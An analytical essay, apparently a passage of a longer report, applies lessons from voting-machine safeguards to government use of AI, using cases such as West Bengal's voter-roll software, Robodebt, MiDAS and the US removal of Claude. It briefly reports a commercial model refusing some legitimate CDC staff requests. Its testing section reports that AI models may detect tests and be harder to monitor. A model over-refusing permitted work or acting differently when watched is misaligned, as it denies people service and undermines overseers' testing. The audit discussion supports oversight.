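The ECI's software affected far more people, and it concerned who could vote rather than how officials counted votes. In mid-2025, the ECI began a "special intensive revision" of the voter rolls to remove people who had died, moved or registered twice. By April 2026, it had removed more than 52 million names in 12 states and one territory, about a tenth of the voters there. Most of these people had died or moved, according to The Star's *India voter register deletions spark outrage over AI use and poll fairness* (2026).

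In December 2025, midway through the revision, the ECI switched on software that checked voters against rolls about 20 years old. Voters had to show that they or an older relative appeared on those rolls. The ECI had scanned the paper rolls and converted the scans to text by computer. In West Bengal, where most of the old rolls were in Bengali, one program converted the names to English spelling and another compared them with the voters' forms.

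The Reporters' Collective's *ECI's software branded 3.66 crore voters as suspects* lists what counted as a "logical discrepancy". The software flagged voters if the names did not match, if more than six people claimed the same ancestor, or if a parent was less than 15 or more than 45 years older. It also flagged anyone whose grandparent was less than 40 years older or whose gender did not fit their name.

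Ordinary spelling habits triggered flags. The Reporters' Collective's *ECI misled the SC on SIR in West Bengal* explains that the conversion changed Xalxo, a surname common in the Oraon community, to Khalkho, and that people who had shortened Mohammed to Md had the same problem.

The software is probably only partly AI, although newspapers called it AI. Programs that read scanned text and convert names between scripts usually learn from examples. The limits on ages and ancestors are rules that somebody wrote. The ECI has not published the program, so outsiders can't tell which part caused which errors.

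The ECI does not seem to have properly tested its conversion of the old rolls either. A senior official told The Reporters' Collective that nobody knew whether the conversion was 95% or 60% accurate. By contrast, the commission's contractors press every button on every voting machine six times before an election. In December, the ECI also switched its software for finding duplicate voters back on, although it had recently told the Supreme Court that the software gave poor results, according to Prabal (2025) in *Election Commission makes rare admission of technical glitch in West Bengal*.

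The glitch in Prabal's title was an incomplete conversion of the 2002 rolls, which made the system report voters as missing when local officials had already found them on the rolls. In late December, the state election office told staff to hold back summonses caused by the error, but the software stayed in use. The table covers the West Bengal cases from the first flags to the appeals.

| Stage in West Bengal | Number |
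|---|---|
| Voters flagged for logical discrepancies, mid-December 2025 | 13.1 million |
| Summonses prepared by 24 January 2026, including voters not found on the old roll | Over 15 million |
| Cases that went to judicial officers | Over 6 million |
| Voters they found eligible | 3.2 million |
| Voters they removed | 2.7 million |
| Appeals lodged by August, for and against voters | 3.81 million |
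| Appeals decided by 7 August | 82,782 |
| Decisions that put or kept the voter on the roll | 75,443 |

The law leaves the decision on each voter to a local registration officer, but the volume of summonses made human review meaningless. The ECI assured the Supreme Court that these officers signed summonses only after "application of mind". Two officers told The Reporters' Collective that they and a few deputies were signing 4,000 to 5,000 a day. For one person working eight hours, 4,000 signatures would leave about seven seconds each.

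The Supreme Court of India then had to improvise a fallback. In February 2026, in *Mostari Banu versus The Election Commission of India* (2026), it described a "trust deficit" between the ECI and the state government and asked serving and retired judges to decide the pending cases. The judges had little time, because the state was due to vote in April. That month, the court also ruled that people with pending appeals could not vote, according to International IDEA's *Electoral roll revision restricts voter participation in West Bengal polls* (2026).

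At least three-quarters of the 13.1 million flags in West Bengal did not lead the judicial officers to remove a voter. No one knows how many of the 2.7 million removals were wrong. *Only 2% of 38 lakh appeals against exclusion decided so far* (Chatterjee) reports a 91% success rate among decided appeals, but this may not reflect the removals as a whole, because the decided cases may not be typical and some were objections to people already on the roll. The number of appeals from removed voters is also disputed. Lawyers for the petitioners put it at about 700,000, according to *SC directs ECI to disclose status of pending appeals* (Supreme Court Observer), while the ECI said it was 2.2 million, according to *Of 38 Lakh Appeals, 22 Lakh Filed By Excluded Voters* (Jain, 2026). At the pace of the first five months, the tribunals would need almost 19 years to decide all the appeals.

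A researcher at the Sabar Institute in Kolkata told Singapore's Straits Times, in a report republished by The Star, that the new filter disproportionately affected Muslims, women and Hindus with roots in East Bengal. The petitioners' lawyers pointed to 31 constituencies where the number of voters removed from the roll exceeded the winner's margin. That doesn't prove that any result would have changed, since nobody knows how many of those voters were eligible or how they would have voted.

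The Supreme Court upheld the revision as a whole on 28 May 2026. In October, it said it had allowed the "logical discrepancy" category only as an interim arrangement and had not yet decided whether the category was legal (Jain, 2026, *'Logical Discrepancy' Category Allowed In Bengal SIR As Interim Arrangement*). In November, seven months after the election, it told the tribunals to hear appeals from removed voters before appeals against the inclusion of other voters (Bakshi, 2026, *Defer Appeals Against Inclusions, Prioritise Appeals Filed By Deleted Voters*). The revision has moved on to Delhi, where more than half of the voters were either off the roll or on the ECI's doubtful list by September, according to The Reporters' Collective's *The Electoral Roll Project*.

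### Removing a supplier from the US government

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting for a top-secret clearance, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. Military users had a version called Claude Gov, whose terms were looser than the public ones but still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used the model, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

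In late 2025, the department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that the law did not account for what AI makes possible in surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. On 24 February 2026, he gave the company three days to accept. He said that if it refused, the department would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products.

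Most agencies had to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, while the Pentagon got six months to remove Claude from military platforms (PBS, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). The State Department moved its internal chatbot to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which had information only up to May 2024 (TechRadar, *Anthropic's Claude models are no longer available*). Department staff who had built their own tools on Claude had until 6 March to move them (Nextgov/FCW, *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat*, 2026). The health department directed its employees to ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, and the Treasury ended all use of Claude (The Star, *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic*, 2026).

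The civilian agencies could switch quickly because rival products were already on the market, an advantage COMELEC never had with its scanners. But a week leaves little time to check whether a tool written for one model works equally well on another. The military systems were harder to change. On 6 March, the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed as soon as practical and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

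Contractors also needed to know whether they could still use Claude. Hegseth had first announced that they could do no business with Anthropic. In court, the government's lawyers took the much narrower position that contractors could use Claude for other customers, and even to write software for a national security system, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

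The courts have disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully. In August 2026, the California court found that it had punished Anthropic for criticising it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and the judge noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruling on a different law, voted two to one to uphold Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's systems. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal, and the Pentagon can keep removing Claude in the meantime.

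Both sides had reason to worry about dependence. A supplier's choices can affect an agency's work, as happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its staff's requests. Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests malice.

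A supplier's own government can also interrupt a service. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and users regained access on 1 July, as Lawfare reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). For those 19 days, any office that relied on the models had to use an older one or another company's.

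### Half of a government in two years

The United Arab Emirates cabinet announced on 23 April 2026 that AI agents would deliver half of government services within two years, according to The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* (2026). The agents are to carry out routine tasks, analyse data and make decisions with little human intervention. The cabinet has since approved a first list of services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, and a programme to train 80,000 federal employees, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*.

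The UAE's training is a sensible precaution, but its plan for judging ministries is less sensible. The government will assess them on how quickly they adopt AI tools and redesign their work, according to News On AIR's *UAE to shift 50% of government services to AI within two years* (2026). A ministry can do well on that measure by switching a service on, whether or not the service makes correct decisions. Unless the government also scores errors and overturned decisions, officials will have a reason to launch before they have finished testing. The deadline is April 2028, so it is too early to judge the results.

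Utah is moving in much smaller steps with AI that prescribes medicine. Although prescribing is not a core state function, the state decides who may do it. In October 2026, it began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), in Becker's Hospital Review, the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards, and from then on only a weekly sample.

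By the same arithmetic used in election audits, if the physicians find no serious error among the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. After 500 patients with no serious error, the upper limit falls to about 0.6%. That is reasonable for acne cream, where most mistakes do little harm, but far too high for decisions about someone's income or right to vote. The early reviews also provide little evidence about later versions of the software, so the state would have to restart the count after a major update.

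### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), about two years after hiring outside contractors to replace its old computers. The software company FAST Enterprises was one of the main suppliers. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with their employers' reports and treated differences as possible fraud. It could spread a worker's earnings for a quarter evenly across the weeks, so someone who worked for one month and then lost the job seemed to have earned money while claiming benefits.

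MiDAS sent suspects a questionnaire, often through an online account they had stopped checking after they found work. If they did not answer within about ten days, MiDAS could find them guilty of fraud without any employee looking at the case. They then had to repay the benefits, plus interest and a penalty of up to four times their value. The state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

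Claimants and their lawyers exposed the errors through appeals and a federal lawsuit in 2015. The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings that August, after almost two years. Robert Charette reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018 that the state's later reviews found that 85% of 40,195 findings made by the software alone were wrong. Of another 22,589 cases in which an employee had played some part, 44% were wrong, bringing the total to about 44,000 false accusations. An employee's involvement roughly halved the error rate, but nearly half of those findings were still wrong.

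Michigan refunded about $21 million. In 2022, the state's Supreme Court ruled that the victims could also sue for damages, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement. A court approved it in 2024, more than ten years after the launch.

### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's Department of Human Services made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Welfare recipients had to report their income every two weeks, while the tax office held annual figures. The automated scheme, known as Robodebt, divided the annual figure by 26 and compared the result with each fortnightly report. Suppose a woman earned 13,000 dollars in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months with no income. Averaging gives her an income of 500 dollars in every fortnight of the year, so the system flags her for hiding income during the months when she earned nothing.

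Staff had used averaging before, but the new scheme relied on it far more and left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were years old. The government adopted the plan in 2015, tried it on a small group in July 2016 and launched it fully that September. The scheme was soon sending about 20,000 letters a week, roughly as many as staff had previously handled in a year.

A longer trial would not have fixed the central fault, since the method was unlawful as well as inaccurate. Government lawyers had warned of this in 2014. In 2017, a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, so it avoided a public court ruling that would have bound it in other cases, and it kept sending letters for more than two years. It gave up the method only in November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that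 a debt challenged by Deanna Amato, a recipient with a legal aid lawyer, was invalid.

In 2021, Australia's Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people under the Robodebt scheme and had collected about A$751 million. The government repaid the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025, it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. A royal commission, the country's highest form of public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report. Its witnesses included the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after the government pursued them for debts.

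## What carries over from voting machines to AI, and what does not

Robodebt and MiDAS followed written rules, so a lawyer could prove that a debt was wrong by redoing the calculation from payslips. With an AI system, often nobody can explain exactly why it treated one claim differently from another. Most of the lessons from voting machines still apply to AI, but several give less protection. One lesson gives more protection, because a government can show people how it decided their case but cannot show voters how a machine counted their ballot.

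### Testing without a single right answer

The Philippine memory-card fault went unnoticed through nine months of testing because nobody had fed the real ballots into the scanners. An agency could avoid that mistake with AI by running the system on its own recent cases, including bad scans, missing pages and misspelt names, while staff went on deciding those cases as usual. Albania did much the same with its ballot-reading software and found faults that appeared only once staff were tired and markings had faded. The trial also has to use a realistic volume of cases, because software that flags 1% of files creates ten reviews in a trial of 1,000 files but 2,000 a month in an agency that handles 200,000 files a month.

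A ten-ballot test works because the poll workers know the right answer. Some AI tasks also have one right answer, such as reading the amount on a payslip or a name on an old voter roll. Others require judgement, and two experienced officials may disagree about whether a claimant has looked hard enough for work or whether an asylum seeker's account is credible. If they disagree on 10% of files, a test can show at most that the software agrees with officials about as often as they agree with each other, not that it is right 99% of the time. An agency can limit the problem by testing the factual steps strictly and leaving the judgement to a person, though this saves less time.

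Critics in Brazil worried that malicious code might detect a test vote and behave well until real voters arrived. An AI model may detect a test even if nobody has planted malicious code. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models tested before release are losing some of the properties that let people monitor them. A model that detects signs of a test may not change its behaviour, and a batch of old benefit claims would probably look less like a test than an artificial scenario. Still, a clean test result before launch is weaker evidence for an AI model than for a scanner. The best remedy is to check real decisions chosen at random after the system has made them.

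### A record that people can take home

Venezuela's tally sheets were strong evidence in 2024 because party agents had copies before the CNE announced a winner. Brazil's electronic file of individual votes was much weaker evidence because the voting software wrote it. An AI system's log has the same weakness if the supplier's software writes it and the supplier stores it. An agency therefore needs its own copy of the documents used in each decision, the system's answer and the version of the system that produced it.

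A language model can write a fluent reason for refusing a claim, but it generates that reason the same way it generates any other text, so the reason may not describe what led to the refusal. A tribunal can still check whether the stated reason is true and whether it legally justifies the refusal.

AI decisions can be easier than vote counts for the people affected to check. Ballot secrecy stops an election authority from sending voters a record of their counted votes, but a benefits agency can send every claimant the facts it used, the rule it applied and instructions for an appeal. A notice showing an assumed income of 500 dollars in every fortnight would have let a Robodebt recipient spot the mistake at once. Hundreds of thousands of people would then have been checking the system's decisions against what they knew about their own cases.

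Appeals alone are not enough, though. People rarely complain about a decision in their favour, so appeals reveal wrong refusals but few wrong approvals. Some people never see the notice, as happened with MiDAS, and tribunals can fall years behind, as in West Bengal. In policing and border control, people may never learn that software played a part in a decision about them.

Everyday use of chatbots can also leave gaps in the record. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports that under new guidance from the US National Archives, federal staff who use AI for "personal convenience" need not follow the rules on keeping records. That is sensible for tidying up an email, but it would be risky for an official who decides a case from a chatbot's summary of the file, because nobody could later prove that the summary had left out a crucial document.

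### Which version made the decision

In the Philippines in 2025, a comparison of hashes showed that the software on the voting machines differed from the audited version. An agency can check an AI model's files the same way if it runs the model on its own computers, but if it uses a model over the internet, it has to trust the version label that the supplier sends with each answer. Even when the model stays the same, changes to its standing instructions, the documents it searches or the filters on its answers can alter decisions.

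The nearest substitute for a hash is a private set of test cases that the agency runs every day. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so the agency has to compare rates of agreement with officials rather than single answers. If the system normally agrees with officials on 96% of 500 test cases and one day agrees on only 90%, the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. Unlike a hash, which changes when a single character changes, the test cases reveal only changes large enough to affect their results.

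An election authority can freeze its software months before a vote and leave it unchanged until the next one. AI suppliers release new models several times a year and retire old ones, so test results soon go out of date. Refusing every update is also unsafe, because some fix security holes or reduce errors. The sensible rule is to keep the old version running until the new one has passed the same tests, which is possible only if the contract requires the supplier to keep the old version available.

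### Replacing the supplier

COMELEC could neither change its scanner software nor buy a substitute for it. Governments that buy AI are better placed, as the US agencies that dropped Claude showed, but those agencies had little time to test the replacements. To switch safely, an agency needs to own everything around the model, including instructions, test cases and records. It should also try a second supplier's model before having to rely on it.

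Testing can also depend on outside providers. International IDEA notes that Australian agencies can use a government-owned test environment to try AI tools without a third-party service.

Few governments could copy Brazil, whose electoral court writes its own voting software, because building a competitive language model takes far more money and expertise than writing a program that counts votes. An agency could instead use an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the numerical parameters so that others can run it on their own computers. The developer then cannot withdraw the model or change it without the agency's knowledge. But source-code review transfers to AI worse than any other election safeguard, because published parameters are not readable the way source code is. Reviewers of a voting program can look for an instruction that moves votes, but nobody can read through billions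 of numbers and confirm that a model has no hidden preference.

Dependence can also spread across departments. Every Brazilian voting machine once used the same encryption key, so one leak could endanger them all, but the risk was limited to elections. If the tax office, the benefits agency and the police use the same AI model, one bad update could affect all three on the same day. Using different suppliers for different functions reduces that risk but requires more contracts and testing.

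### Checking 200,000 decisions a month

Suppose an agency uses AI to make 200,000 decisions a month, and officials re-examine 3,000 of them chosen at random. They find no errors. When a random sample of $n$ decisions is clean, the true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at the 95% confidence level:

$$\frac{3}{3{,}000}=0.1\%\qquad\qquad 0.1\%\times 200{,}000=200$$

The sample is consistent with the agency making up to 200 wrong decisions a month. In an election, an error rate of 0.1% matters only if the race is extremely close, because the result is a single total and most margins are far wider. Administrative decisions have no margin to absorb errors, so each of the 200 wrong decisions may cost somebody a month's income.

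The sample can also hide a bad office. Suppose 100 offices each make 2,000 decisions a month. One has a faulty scanner that causes errors in 5% of its decisions, or 100 a month, and the other offices make no mistakes. The sample of 3,000 will miss all 100 wrong decisions about 22% of the time. More often than not, it will include one or two, which looks like an excellent result. India's paper-slip checks have the same problem, because they are strong for the whole country but weak for a single seat. The affected group could also be people with one surname, as with the Oraon voters in West Bengal.

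The agency would need about 280 checks that find no errors in each office, or 28,000 in total, to show that every office's error rate is below 1%. The table is based on a proper review taking 15 minutes and a reviewer working 150 hours a month.

| Cases that people examine each month | Number of cases | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| One sample for the whole agency | 3,000 | 5 |
| A sample large enough for each office | 28,000 | 47 |
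| Every case | 200,000 | 333 |

Even the stricter check takes about a seventh of the work of deciding every case by hand, so an agency can do serious auditing and still save a lot of labour.

These figures assume that reviewers recognise every error they see. Paper slips are simple to count because each one shows a name, but an official checking an AI decision will often accept the computer's answer if they see it first. If reviewers catch only half of the errors, they could find none in a sample of 3,000 even though the true error rate is 0.2%, or 400 wrong decisions a month. Reviewers should therefore decide each sampled case without seeing the AI's answer, and a second official should settle any case where the two differ.

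The agency should set the rules for checking decisions before it sees any results. Staff outside the team that runs the system should draw the cases to check after the decisions are final, with a set number from every office and from small groups that the software may treat badly. The agency should also decide in advance how many errors will stop the system and who can stop it. After an error, it should add checks in the same office or group, whereas India's experts proposed adding them across the whole country for voting machines.

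An agency that finds one wrong decision also needs to look for others, because the same fault has probably produced more. Detailed logs make this much easier. If the agency learns that the software misread one kind of payslip, it can search for every case that involved such a payslip and correct them all without waiting for people to appeal. Australia's welfare department instead kept sending Robodebt letters after a tribunal had ruled against its method.

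### Stages and a way back

Brazil's first stage covered about 30% of voters, so a serious failure would not have affected the rest. An agency can limit the damage from AI in the same way, by starting with a few offices or one kind of case. If it chooses the first offices by lottery, it can measure the system's effect by comparing them with the others. Fujiwara used Brazil's staggered rollout to make a similar comparison.

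A staged rollout provides less information about AI than about voting machines. Election officials know by the next morning how many machines broke down, but a wrong decision on a benefit may come to light only when the claimant wins an appeal months later. The first stage should therefore last at least as long as a typical appeal. Robodebt went from a small trial to a full launch in about two months. A new model can also replace the old one between stages, and then the second stage no longer builds on the first.

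The Philippines could go back to hand counting in 2004, and the Netherlands in 2008, because people still knew how to do it and had enough time. A benefits agency's fallback is trained staff. No government will keep 333 spare officials to replace the system in the example above, but it could keep the 47 reviewers, who maintain their skills by deciding cases by hand every day. In an emergency, they could handle the most urgent claims, and the government could extend deadlines for everyone else.

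This fallback fails if the software creates work that people never did before, such as Robodebt's letters or the summonses from the ECI's software. No manual process could have taken over either job. An agency can avoid the problem by letting software open no more cases than its staff can properly review.

### What the rules require

In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs how federal agencies operate, issued two memoranda on AI. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* covers how agencies use AI, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* covers how they buy it. The strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal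 AI policy*, OMB kept much of the Biden administration's framework.

Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, added a standard contract clause in October 2026. The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many that public authorities use.

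| Lesson from elections | US federal rules | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic tests | Required before use, with test data that the supplier should not see | Required before sale or use |
| Independent record | Documentation, and traceability where possible | Automatic logs, which users must keep for at least six months |
| Known version | Reassessment after major changes; notice of harmful changes within seven days | New assessment after substantial changes |
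| Replaceable supplier | Contract terms against lock-in | No such rule |
| Sampling of decisions | Periodic human review where feasible, with no set sample | Monitoring after launch, with no set sample |
| Rollout in stages | Optional pilots, exempt from most safeguards | Optional supervised trials |
| Way back | A fail-safe where practicable | A person must be able to override or stop the system |

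The US rules cover much of the list, and their terms on lock-in go further than anything COMELEC had in 2009. Their gaps are mostly in which systems they cover. OMB's definition of AI leaves out software that follows only rules written by people, so MiDAS and Robodebt would probably not have been subject to the high-impact safeguards. Both memoranda exclude national security systems. Pilots of "limited scale and duration" are also exempt, but OMB gives no figures for either limit.

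Agencies also decide for themselves which uses are high-impact. They had until 3 April 2026 to apply the safeguards to those uses or stop them. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs documented its safeguards for 90 high-impact uses and withdrew or retired four others. The Department of Energy reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses, including Microsoft's Copilot, so the safeguards no longer applied. NASA said its single high-impact use had proper protections, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. Several departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update.

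Some reclassifications are probably correct, since an assistant for drafting documents rarely decides anyone's rights. Hiring is a harder case. OMB presumes that AI for screening job applicants is high-impact, but FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) describes advice from the government's personnel office that tools that help evaluate applicants probably aren't high-impact. A tool that ranks 500 applicants for a manager who reads only the top 20 in practice rejects the other 480.

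The new contract clause lets the government test a model and suspend its use at any time. The supplier must report changes that make the model materially more biased, less safe or less accurate within seven days. If the clause allows suppliers to report after making the change, an agency handling 200,000 decisions a month could make about 47,000 with the altered model before hearing of it. OMB encourages agencies, but does not require them, to make suppliers meet performance standards before deploying a new version, or restore the old one if it falls short. Requiring this would do more good than shortening the reporting deadline.

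Checks can also come at the wrong time. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) found that agencies had trouble working out when in a purchase to assess the risks. In 2010, COMELEC opened its source code to reviewers too late for their findings to change much. An agency that assesses an AI system only after signing the contract will be in much the same position.

The EU's duties are stricter on logs and human control, but for most stand-alone systems the supplier carries out the required assessment itself. India has a similar weakness, since the companies that build its voting machines also check them for tampering. The EU's duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Stand-alone systems include those used in migration, education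 and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

EU lawmakers reasonably gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay, since suppliers would have had to guess what compliance meant. But governments did not have to postpone using the systems. A public authority that starts using a high-risk system before December 2027 and does not significantly change its design has until 2 August 2030 to comply. In the Philippines, too, the checks were delayed but the launch date did not change.

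### The cost of waiting

Supporters of faster AI adoption argue that delay also harms people. In a statement from the White House (2025), Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed needless bureaucracy and outdated procurement for a widening gap in the government's adoption of AI. Brazil's experience is a better argument for speed. Its voting machines let many poorly educated people whose paper ballots had not counted cast valid votes, and another four years of paper ballots would have kept losing those votes.

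The same reasoning applies to office work. Suppose caseworkers get 5% of 200,000 monthly decisions wrong and an AI system would get 2% wrong. Each month of delay then leaves 6,000 more people with a wrong decision, not counting those stuck in a queue. OMB accepts this in principle, since its impact assessments must consider the effects "of using or not using AI".

The argument is weak because it assumes a 2% error rate for the software, and nobody knows that rate before a realistic test. Most of the fraud findings that MiDAS made on its own were wrong. An agency also needs to measure its caseworkers' error rate, since few agencies know it precisely. Running the software alongside staff for a few months would supply both figures. People who want to move fast have the most reason to want this comparison, because without it they cannot show that delay is doing harm.

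An average error rate can also hide whom the errors affect. Caseworkers' mistakes are spread across many kinds of claimant, and a second caseworker may well correct them. Software tends to repeat its mistakes on the same people, who may fail again every time they reapply. A system with a lower overall error rate could still be worse for a minority with unusual names or irregular earnings, so the government would need results for those groups before calling the change an improvement.

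Haste does not always save time either. In West Bengal, the ECI's quick software left millions of voters waiting for a ruling, and the legal aftermath of Robodebt lasted years longer than a proper trial of the system would have. Some uses need less caution, and an agency can soon let AI sort documents or draft letters for an official to check. The agency could also let AI approve straightforward claims, provided the agency does not later demand the money back from people who answered honestly. Agencies should wait for the evidence before using AI for refusals, penalties or removals from a voter roll.

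Deadlines are usually less strict for AI than for elections. COMELEC had to hold a vote on 10 May 2010 whether or not the scanners were ready. A ministry replacing a working process can nearly always run the old one for another month. A defence ministry may have to keep pace with a rival, and an agency whose old computers are failing may be unable to delay. But the UAE set its own two-year target for moving half of its services to AI agents, and it can change that target if the tests go badly.
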